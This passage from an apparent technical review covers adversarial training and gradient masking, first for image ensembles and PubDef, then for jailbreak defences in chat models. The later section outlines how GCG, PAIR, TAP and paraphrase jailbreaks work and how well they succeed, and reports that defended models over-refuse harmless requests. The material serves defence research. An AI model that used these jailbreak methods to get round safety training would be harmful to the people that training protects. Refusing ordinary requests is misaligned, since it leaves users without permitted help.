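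Member i's parameters are not used to compute the adversarial images it trains on at that step, so changing its own loss surface does not weaken those images. If member j produced weaker images, only the other members' losses would fall, so no update pushes j to do so. The decoupling is still looser than with frozen networks, because each member keeps changing in response to the others, and over many batches the ensemble influences the perturbations it trains on.

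DVERGE did stop most attacks from transferring between members of the ensemble. With three members and ε at 0.03 (just under 8/255), only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. For ADP, an earlier method that makes members assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, 60–70% did. GAL, which makes members' gradients dissimilar, left two of its three members so alike that more than 80% transferred between them. But DVERGE was sensitive to its settings. In a five-member ensemble trained with a larger ε, 79% of one member's adversarial examples fooled another, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

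The table shows the accuracy of eight-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.03. In the transfer tests, an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 adversarial versions of it correctly.

| Ensemble | Clean pictures | Transfer from undefended ensembles | Transfer from the attacker's own copies of the defence | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.4% | 0% | – | 0% |
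| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| PGD training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with PGD training | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

DVERGE's 65.0% is a large gain over the earlier ensemble methods, with a loss of about three points in clean accuracy. But an attacker who trains copies of the defence to use as sources cuts the 65.0% to 32.0%, and white-box PGD cuts it to 10.7%. DVERGE is weak under white-box attack because an ensemble member can satisfy its objective by switching to a different set of non-robust features. Adding PGD training to DVERGE gave slightly better transfer robustness than PGD training alone and 5.6 points more clean accuracy, but eight points less accuracy under white-box attack.

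Transferred attacks did more damage to ADP than white-box PGD did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Yang and colleagues pointed this out at a smaller budget, where ADP's accuracy was 0.4% under transferred attacks and 4.9% under white-box PGD.

### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains why GAL can fail even when two networks' gradients at a picture are perpendicular. GAL is based on the idea that a step along one gradient should then hardly change the other network's loss. But when the loss surfaces curve sharply, the networks' decision boundaries can nearly coincide while their gradients at the picture point in unrelated directions. A local bend, like the kink in the worked example, turns the gradient at the picture without moving the distant boundary.

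The paper therefore brings in smoothness, meaning a limit β on how fast the gradient can change from one point to another. Take two models F and G, and an attack that tries to make both give the same wrong label with a perturbation of straight-line length at most ε. For small enough ε, the probability that it succeeds on both is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

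The terms ξ<sub>F</sub> and ξ<sub>G</sub> are the models' average losses on clean pictures, and ℓ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest loss either model gives for the attacker's chosen label on a clean picture. B is the largest gradient size, and S is the largest cosine similarity between the two gradients. Lower similarity, smaller gradients and smoother models all tighten the bound. Lowering similarity alone has little effect, because reducing S from 1 to 0 reduces the bracket only from 2 to about 1.71, whereas halving B halves the whole middle term.

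TRS adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss for every pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x\ell_F,\nabla_x\ell_G)\big|\;+\;\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\|_2\Big)$$

The first part is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. It uses the absolute value because exactly opposite gradients would make the members' predictions conflict. The second part penalizes the size of the gradients at the point within a distance δ of the picture where they are largest. λ<sub>a</sub> and λ<sub>b</sub> set the strength of each part.

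*TRS* also reports white-box tests of ensembles trained with only some of these parts. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02 (about 5/255).

| Training | FGSM | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, a classical ensemble method | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradient similarity penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Similarity penalty, and gradient size at the picture itself | 35.8% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 15.1% |
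| DVERGE | 63.8% | 10.5% |

The ensemble trained with the similarity penalty alone had twice AdaBoost's accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD. This looks like gradient masking, because the penalty depends only on the gradients at the image itself, and training can satisfy it by changing their directions only there. Full TRS makes this harder by also searching the neighbourhood of each image for large gradients. It had the best accuracy under PGD, but that was only 15.1%, even with a perturbation budget well below the usual one.

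*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) later retested three-member ensembles trained with DVERGE, ADP or TRS and found that no member was robust on its own. This is expected, because these methods are designed only to stop attacks from transferring between members. It becomes a serious problem if the defender lets a randomly chosen member classify each picture. Such randomized ensembles seemed fairly robust against a standard form of PGD, but an attack designed for them did far more damage, especially to those trained with TRS and DVERGE.

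### Which model to attack during training

Adversarially training an ensemble requires choosing which model's gradients the training attack uses, a choice that does not arise with a single network. In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) call an attack coupled to a model when it is optimized against that model, and decoupled when it is optimized against another. In an ensemble, an attack can be coupled to a member or to the deployed average, but usually not to both, a problem they named the dilemma of decoupling.

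If the training program attacks each member separately, each member trains on the perturbations that harm it most. But an attacker with white-box access will attack the average of the members, and the program has never searched for the perturbation that harms that average most. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison in which ensembles of separately trained members were less robust than ensembles trained on attacks against the whole ensemble.

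If the program attacks the whole ensemble instead, no member trains on its own worst perturbations, so each is weaker by itself. All the members also train on the same pictures and become more alike. The ensemble then behaves much like a single large network and again influences the attack it trains on.

The worked example can illustrate what this renewed coupling allows. The kinked model is exactly the average of two other models, 1 + 2x and 1 + 2x − 8·clip(x, −0.1, 0.1). FGSM on the average follows its misleading slope to x = +1, where the training loss is only 0.072. FGSM on the first member alone moves the input to x = −1, where the average gives the wrong label. One badly kinked member, like the second model with its misleading slope, can therefore weaken the attack on the whole ensemble, while an attack on the unkinked member still finds an input that the ensemble misclassifies.

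Hwang and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging weights instead of outputs. During PGD training, they keep a moving average of one network's recent weights and load it into the network at the end of each epoch. When sets of weights are close, a network using their average behaves much like an ensemble of the separate networks. The training attack is then nearly optimal for both the current network and the average. Because this method accepts coupling, its protection against masking depends on the strength of PGD.

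Experiments do not clearly favour attacking the whole ensemble or attacking each member during training. Yang and colleagues found that attacking the whole ensemble worked better for ordinary PGD training, but that attacking each member worked better with DVERGE. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) attack the whole ensemble but update each member with its own optimizer. When training a member, they give extra weight to images on which the other members disagree, because that member's answer is most likely to decide the ensemble's prediction there. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, their ensemble kept 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.27% for DVERGE and 39.06% for TRS.

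Those scores for the older methods almost certainly include adversarial training, because three-member DVERGE without it scored only 2.2% under PGD in Yang and colleagues' tests. A single ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples with averaged weights scored 50.49% under AutoAttack in the benchmark that Pan co-wrote. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to expect diversity to provide much white-box robustness.

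The exact measure of diversity may not matter much either. *Two is Better than One* (2025) trained ensembles of compressed networks with four different diversity losses, including those of ADP, GAL and DVERGE. On ResNet-18, each reported accuracy varied by at most two points across the losses, though DVERGE's was usually the best.

### An attacker limited to public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, begin with the attacker. They argue that a company can keep its model's parameters secret, return only labels, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. The easiest remaining attack is to download a public model trained for the same task, compute perturbations on it and hope that they transfer. Their threat model covers this attacker, who

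- has full access to every public model for the task and can run any known attack on it,
- cannot train or fine-tune a network, and
- can submit adversarial pictures but cannot refine them through a long series of queries.

The second restriction makes this attacker much weaker than the non-interactive black-box attacker of 2017, who can train a source model.

PubDef trains one network on clean pictures and on perturbations from several public models:

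$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i}\pi_i\,L\big(\theta,\;A_i(S_i,x,y),\;y\big)\Big]$$

S<sub>i</sub> is a public source model, A<sub>i</sub> is an attack that returns an altered picture, and π<sub>i</sub> is the weight given to that pair of source and attack. The altered picture A<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>, x, y) does not depend on θ, so updating θ leaves it unchanged, and training can lower the second term only by classifying the altered pictures better. Training therefore cannot reach the degenerate minimum by changing those pictures, although fixed perturbations still test the model only at the points they produce.

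Some versions of PubDef let the weights π<sub>i</sub> depend on the learner. The version with the best ImageNet result gives more weight to attacks on which the learner's loss has recently been high. The learner's loss then affects how often it trains on each attack, but not the altered pictures themselves. This weighting also works against masking, because failing on an attack increases that attack's weight.

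Fixed perturbations also save computation, as in the 2017 method. If T is the time for one epoch of PGD training, preparing the perturbations once takes about 16T with four sources, and each epoch of PubDef training takes 0.2T. Fifty epochs take 26T including preparation, compared with 50T for PGD training.

### The game between attacker and defender

Sitawarin and colleagues use game theory to decide how to train against several sources. The attacker chooses a source and an attack, the defender chooses a network, and the defender's payoff is the resulting accuracy.

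In their simple game, the attacker runs PGD on one of four public models. The defender has four networks, each trained against perturbations from one of those models. Each network does well against its own source and worse against some of the others. If the defender always used the same network, the attacker could choose a source that network was not trained against, so the defender's best strategy is to choose a network at random, with suitable probabilities.

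Suppose there were only two sources, and each network had 95% accuracy against its own source and 50% against the other. Choosing either network with equal probability would give an average accuracy of 72.5% whichever source the attacker used. The actual game has four sources, and accuracy is 73.0% at the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy.

The defender can do much better by training one network against all four sources with equal weights. Its accuracy on the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%, so an attacker who knows these figures and chooses the best source still leaves it with 90.4%, 17.4 points above the equilibrium of the simple game. A single network can evidently learn all four kinds of protection at once, whereas a random choice among specialists provides only one at a time. The larger game, in which the defender may choose any parameters,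 has no known efficient solution, so 90.4% is a good result but has not been proven optimal.

### Results against 264 transfer attacks

For the main test, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models for each dataset, 12 with ordinary training and 12 with some form of robust training. They ran 11 attack algorithms on each model, making 264 transfer attacks per dataset. They had trained PubDef on at most four of these, all using plain PGD. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under the most damaging attack.

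| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best PGD-trained network of the same architecture | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% / 59.6% | 6.3% / 2.1% | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

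PubDef has the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets. It also keeps most of the undefended network's clean accuracy, losing 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on ImageNet and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. DVERGE did poorly on CIFAR-100 more because its training failed than because its protection was weak, since the ensemble could not classify clean images either. Without adversarial training, DVERGE had 33.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and TRS had 30.1%. These figures are lower than DVERGE's own tests suggested, probably because half the source models here were robust networks, while those tests mainly used undefended ones.

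The comparison with PGD training is cleanest on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the lists of source models include what appears to be the PGD-trained baseline, since the network and the paper it comes from are the same. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues left it out when testing the baseline, the strongest "transfer" attack on that network was a white-box attack. The results are consistent with this: the baseline lost 43% of its correct answers on ImageNet and 52% on CIFAR-100, but only 19% on CIFAR-10, where it is not on the list. Someone who deploys a public network is exposed to such an attack, but a defender who trains a private network with PGD would probably do better than 36.2% on ImageNet.

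PGD-trained networks have also improved. The leading ImageNet network on RobustBench comes within a point of PubDef on clean images and, if the perturbation budgets match, under attack as well. The latter score comes from AutoAttack, though, which has full access to the network. The architectures differ, so this does not show that PGD training would match PubDef on the ResNet-50 that Sitawarin and colleagues used.

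The scoring also favours every defence in the table. Each score assumes that the attacker uses one pair of source model and algorithm on every picture. The threat model allows several attempts, and an attacker who tried different pairs on the same picture would succeed more often. Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a picture counts as defended only if it survives every attack.

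### Why a few sources protect against many

PubDef lost little accuracy on attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst attack used in training and 88.6% under the worst of all 264 attacks. The same comparison showed a drop from 52.6% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.6% to 63.0% on ImageNet.

This result depends on which sources the defender chooses. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the public models by training method and took one from each of four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each value, adversarial training with a limit on the straight-line distance, and training for resistance to corruptions such as noise and blur. They then removed one group at a time on CIFAR-10.

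| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Without the ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Without the model trained on per-value changes | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Without the model trained on straight-line distance | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption-resistant model | 94.9% | 56.9% |

In each case, the worst attack came from the missing group. Replacing the missing source with a second one from another group, to keep the total at four, led to the same conclusion, though the loss for the corruption group was noticeably smaller. Using 8, 12 or all 24 sources raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

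In the 2017 ImageNet experiments, most of the benefit came from decoupling, and adding another source helped very little. Here every version is fully decoupled, yet the choice of sources changes accuracy by more than 30 points. The two findings are compatible because the 2017 sources and the networks in the transfer test were all ordinary networks. Decoupling prevents the model being trained from weakening the attacks it trains on, but the sources determine which attacks it learns to resist.

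Choosing source models at random also lowers accuracy. With one random model from each group, PubDef averaged 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.2% on CIFAR-100, still above the PGD-trained baselines. With fully random sources, it averaged 62.9% on CIFAR-10, below the baseline. Part of PubDef's score therefore depends on a selection procedure that measures transfer from all the public models. That procedure changed one source model on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, so on those datasets the models not used in training were not entirely new to the defence.

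*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety in a different task, detecting manipulated images. Detectors trained on several attacks and source models resisted transferred attacks better, and leaving any one attack out of training raised the attack success rate in every setting tested.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that PubDef generalizes because transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space of allowed changes. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between perturbations was 0.23 within the group of networks trained on per-value changes and 0.24 within the group trained on straight-line distance. For three randomly chosen pictures, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation within each of these groups. The dimension count is weaker evidence than it seems because each group had only 44 perturbations per picture, which can span at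 most 43 dimensions once their average is removed. The explanation also fits ordinary networks poorly, since the average similarity between their perturbations was only 0.04.

Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, offer a possible answer for ordinary networks. They averaged the perturbations that ten ImageNet classifiers produced for the same picture and compared the result with the picture's fine detail, measured with an edge-detecting filter. The similarity was close to zero for a single classifier but about −0.2 for the average of ten, so the shared part of the perturbations tends to cancel fine detail. Each perturbation may contain a small common component that is hard to detect among the parts specific to one network. This similarity accounts for only about 4% of the averaged perturbation's squared length, so most of the perturbation remains unexplained. Sharpening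 pictures before the attacker received them reduced the success rate of targeted transfer attacks from 10.7% to 4.1%, which supports the idea that the common component matters.

Shared weaknesses among public models help both attackers and defenders. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure these weaknesses by the smallest number of distinct perturbations of a picture that together fool a given share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. If it takes three perturbations to fool 17 of 20 models, the value at 85% coverage is 0.15. On MNIST, pools with more varied architectures and training methods needed more perturbations.

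In another experiment, 20 varied classifiers learned from digits labelled by a common teacher network. Fewer distinct perturbations were then needed to fool 85% of the classifiers, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. If public models increasingly learn from the same few teachers, a defence like PubDef can cover them by training against fewer source models, but attackers will also need fewer attempts to fool models deployed without such a defence.

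### White-box and query attacks on PubDef

An attacker who obtains PubDef's parameters can reduce its accuracy to 0% by running PGD with enough steps. PubDef is trained on perturbations computed from other networks' gradients, and its own gradients lead to different points within the perturbation budget. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend PubDef only where the parameters can stay secret, which rules out models that run on users' own devices.

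Query attacks can also find these points without the parameters. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square, the random-search attack from AutoAttack, which here receives the score for every class. In the last three rows, the defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every query.

| Defence | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
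| PGD training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Noise only | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| PGD training and noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef and noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries is 58.5 points below that of PGD training. On CIFAR-100, PubDef's accuracy falls to 0.3%, below the undefended network's 1.8%. On ImageNet, it is 32.3%, compared with 57.6% for PGD training.

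Adding noise raises PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries from 8.8% to 79.8%, slightly above PGD training with the same noise. It also reduces PubDef's advantage over PGD training in clean accuracy from 10.8 points to 3.9. With half as much noise, PubDef has 92.6% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack is 75.6%, slightly below PGD training's 76.5%.

Most of this protection comes from the noise, which raises an undefended network from 0.2% to 66.2%. This result calls for caution because Square is poorly suited to randomized models, as Boytsov and colleagues found with their random ensembles. An attacker could remove some of the noise by repeating each query and averaging the scores. This would take many more queries, so the defence also depends on the limits and monitoring that the threat model assumes.

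### Stronger source models

PubDef's threat model allows attacks computed on several public models at once. Sitawarin and colleagues tried three ensembles of four source models each, with all 11 attack algorithms. The strongest ensemble attack left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was weaker than the strongest attack from a single source.

Attacks that combine sources have since become stronger. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 20 public ImageNet models and drew four at random for each step of the attack. This Selective Ensemble Attack takes no more time per step than using the same four models throughout, but the perturbation has to work on many more networks. With momentum and ε at 16/255, it fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 2017 on 89.6% of images, compared with 69.1% for four fixed models. Combined with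 stronger transfer methods, it reached 96.4%.

There seems to be no published test of this attack on PubDef. The results on the 2017 network are a poor guide to how PubDef would perform, because that network was trained only on Step-LL perturbations from ordinary models. But they show that four-model ensembles are no longer a demanding test, and an attacker limited to public models could use this attack without training anything.

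PubDef's threat model excludes attackers who can train a network. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect suitable images, label them by paying people or querying the target model, and train a private source model. They did not measure how well PubDef would resist such an attack.

The closest evidence comes from DVERGE, whose accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% with three members and from 65.0% to 32.0% with eight when the source models were new ensembles also trained with DVERGE. PubDef may be exposed in the same way. Its source models are public, so an attacker who knows the method can download them, train a second PubDef network and run PGD on it. Both networks would have learned to resist much the same perturbations, and they may well share other weaknesses. How similar those weaknesses are is an open question that a fairly small experiment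 could answer.

The attacker would not need to train the second network if someone else published one. It would then be a public model that existing PubDef networks had not trained against. Something similar happened in the 2017 competition, where other teams used the ensemble-trained network as a source for their attacks after its release.

*MAPE* (2026) extends the idea of reusable protection by training a separate network, on perturbations from several source models, to remove perturbations before classification. The same network also protected classifiers that were not used in its training, including VGG-19 and a vision transformer. Such reuse is convenient, but it also lets attackers target many systems by copying or imitating one component. Uesato and colleagues had already shown that a defence of this general kind can lose all its accuracy when the attack uses gradients from the whole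 system.

No defender can test every source model that an attacker might train, so Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend testing a sample that includes at least one source similar to the target and one dissimilar to it. They measure similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the networks' internal responses to the same pictures, and suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for similar sources and 0.35 for dissimilar ones. They do not test this procedure. For PubDef, the first similar source to try would be a second network trained with the same method.

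## Language models trained against attacks on themselves

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway, and adversarial training teaches the model to refuse jailbreaks too. If the training program finds jailbreaks with the model's own gradients, training could in principle weaken the attack instead of teaching the model to refuse, as happened with the ImageNet networks of 2017. This failure is harder to detect in text than in images.

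A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't change one slightly, the way they could brighten a pixel, and has to search through possible replacements instead.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced a standard test for jailbreaks and defences that lets the attacker use any prompt. Comparisons of transferred and white-box attacks on images relied on both having the same budget. Two jailbreak methods usually search different sets of prompts, so a higher success rate for one doesn't show that the other missed any successful prompts in its own set.

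The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, so a good defence keeps it low. HarmBench uses a fine-tuned language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this judge agreed with human labels on 93.2% of answers. Gradient attacks cannot optimize the judge's verdict directly, so they instead raise the probability of one particular harmful answer.

A model may fail on new jailbreaks because it weakened its training attack, so that the search misses harmful prompts of the kind it was looking for, or because the training attack covered too few kinds of prompt. To tell these apart, a researcher can keep the kind of prompt fixed and search harder, for example by running more steps, searching without gradients, or trying prompts computed on other models. If the harder search finds prompts that work, the training attack had become weak. If it fails while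 other kinds of prompt succeed, the coverage was too narrow.

### R2D2 and its training attack

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), one of the first adversarial training methods to make a chat model substantially more robust. It trains the model against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to improve the string.

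GCG needs about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, far too long to start afresh for every update. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts. For each of 500 updates, the program draws eight of them, improves them for five steps against the current model, and then trains the model on

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, t the harmful text that GCG tried to elicit, r a fixed refusal, and p<sub>θ</sub> the probability the model gives to a text. The first term makes the harmful text less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. A third term, for ordinary conversations, keeps the model from lowering its loss by refusing everything, which would make it robust but useless.

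The parameters influence both the prompts and the loss, so R2D2 has the same coupling as image training. But misleading gradients probably weaken GCG less than FGSM. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) counted 2,565 forward passes and only five backward passes for each R2D2 training example. Most of the computation therefore goes into testing changes to the prompt on the model itself. If the gradients were misleading, the candidate changes would be worse, but the attack would still keep the best of them.

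The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr, a chat model built on the same base model but without safety training. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target's answers.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on the model itself | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG transferred from four other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt, a similar gradient attack | 60.5% | 5.5% |
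| AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Training removed 92% of GCG's success but only 9% of TAP's. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different attacks.

Prompts computed on other models were less effective against R2D2 than those computed on R2D2 itself, which is the opposite of the 2017 pattern. The transferred prompts were effective against Qwen 7B Chat, which was not one of the four source models. They succeeded 38.3% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the plain requests.

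Surprisingly, GCG attacks lowered R2D2's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with a background passage. The rate was 48.0% with no attack, 21.0% when GCG was run on R2D2 itself, and zero with GCG strings transferred from other models. On Zephyr, GCG raised the rate slightly, from 86.0% to 90.0%. R2D2 seems to have learned to treat a meaningless string as a sign of a harmful request, much as some image networks learned to read the label from the FGSM pattern. This cue also works for strings from other models, so it doesn't depend on misdirected gradients, but it doesn't help against fluent prompts. Adding similar strings to harmless requests and counting the refusals would test this explanation.

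Other evidence points to narrow coverage. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused both harmful and harmless requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests phrased politely. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands. *MixAT* (2025) reports that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 3 of 40 HarmBench requests but on 35 of 40 harmful requests from another collection, XSTest.

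That 7.5% is far below the 48.0% in HarmBench and the 40% that Xhonneux and colleagues measured. They also found that R2D2 behaves very differently with and without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, which may explain some of the disagreement. PAIR's results also vary widely between runs. In three runs against a single model, *MixAT* recorded success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%, so small differences between defences in such tests mean little.

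### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the attack by perturbing the embeddings instead of the text. Their attack can move each token's embedding by up to ε, which they set at 5–10% of the average embedding size. It takes ten gradient steps to search for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, and the model then learns to refuse with that perturbation applied. Each training example takes about 128 times less computation than in R2D2.

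Training on perturbed embeddings limits the size of the perturbation and searches a continuous space, as adversarial training on images does. It therefore carries the same risk that the model will distort its loss surface around each prompt. It also may not cover the attacks that real text can produce, since most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text.

Training on these perturbations did protect against text attacks. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against the trained Zephyr, but it still succeeded often against the trained Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. A variant of the method called CAPO, which compares the trained model with the original to keep it useful, made Phi-3-Mini withstand every attack in the paper's main tests. Fine-tuning another model in the same way without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations provided a useful training signal for at least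 part of training.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under the embedding attack and under GCG, and concluded that robustness to one indicates robustness to the other. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the calculation used only four models. Both attacks use the model's gradients, so gradient masking could raise or lower the two losses together.

A version with a single step of size ε gave similar robustness, which is surprising because single-step training often fails on images. But Xhonneux and colleagues measured robustness mainly with text attacks, and catastrophic overfitting would show up most clearly under a many-step embedding attack with the same ε, started from several random points.

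In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models against perturbations to their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They used PGD to find perturbations at four depths that produce a harmful answer, with a separate size limit at each depth. They combined these with embedding perturbations and tested Llama 3 8B on jailbreaks that were not part of training.

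| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that their automatic judge sometimes marked mostly harmless answers as harmful, so the true rates may be even lower. Testing by hand still turned up prompts that worked.

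Latent training gives the model another way to weaken the attack it trains against. The perturbation is limited to a fixed distance, but training can make the layers before it produce larger activations, so that the same perturbation has less effect. Comparing activation sizes before and after training would reveal this. It is unlikely to fully explain the results here, because larger activations alone would not stop jailbreaks made of ordinary text.

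The loss of usefulness varies between tests. Sheshadri and colleagues' model complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests in their own set. *MixAT* tested a released Llama 3 model with latent training on XSTest's harmless requests, which are designed to look suspicious. That model answered 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original, so some of the robustness comes from refusing too much.

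Embedding-level training was still in use in 2026. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes it as an alternative that takes less compute than searching over text. Recent theory has focused on how far protection extends beyond the attacks used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result that training on adversarial strings of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones.

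*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why perturbing embeddings during training should help against changes to the input itself, using a simplified attention model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. Training perturbs the examples' embeddings, while the test attack alters the last few examples directly. The analysis supports the idea that protection carries over from embeddings to inputs, but the model is so simple that this is weak evidence about whether a large network would distort its gradients instead.

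### Mixing paraphrases with embedding perturbations

*MixAT* widens the coverage by starting from a rewritten request. A separate language model paraphrases the harmful request using persuasion strategies, and the embedding attack then searches around the paraphrase. The allowed inputs are

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where R(x) is the set of paraphrases of request x, and x′ + δ stands for the embeddings of a paraphrase plus a perturbation. By default, half the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the original requests. The learner's parameters influence δ but not x′, so the attack is partly decoupled.

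The table shows results for Zephyr on 40 harmful requests. The "any attack" column counts a request as a failure if any of seven tests, including plain requests, TAP and AutoDAN, produced a harmful answer. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
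|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding perturbations | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

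R2D2, which was trained on GCG, and the paraphrase-trained model each resist the attack used in their training. But R2D2 fails on 65.0% of paraphrases, and the paraphrase-trained model fails on 55.0% of GCG prompts. Nothing the paraphrase-trained model learned could change the paraphrases, so it cannot have weakened its training attack. Its failure on GCG must come from training on too narrow a range of attacks, which makes the same explanation more likely for R2D2.

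Mixing the two attacks also helped against attacks not used in training, such as PAIR and human-written jailbreaks. Adding GCG prompts reduced the remaining weakness but made training several times slower. The gains varied by model. With MixAT training, the any-attack rate was 7.5% for Qwen2.5-32B but 52.5% for Mistral-7B, where GCG alone succeeded 40.0% of the time.

*MixAT* includes a transfer test that bears on whether training had weakened GCG. For every defence, GCG computed on the defended model itself succeeded at least as often as GCG computed on any of three Zephyr-based models, which is again the opposite of the 2017 pattern. On the MixAT-trained Zephyr, for example, GCG prompts computed on that model succeeded 12.5% of the time, and transferred prompts never succeeded.

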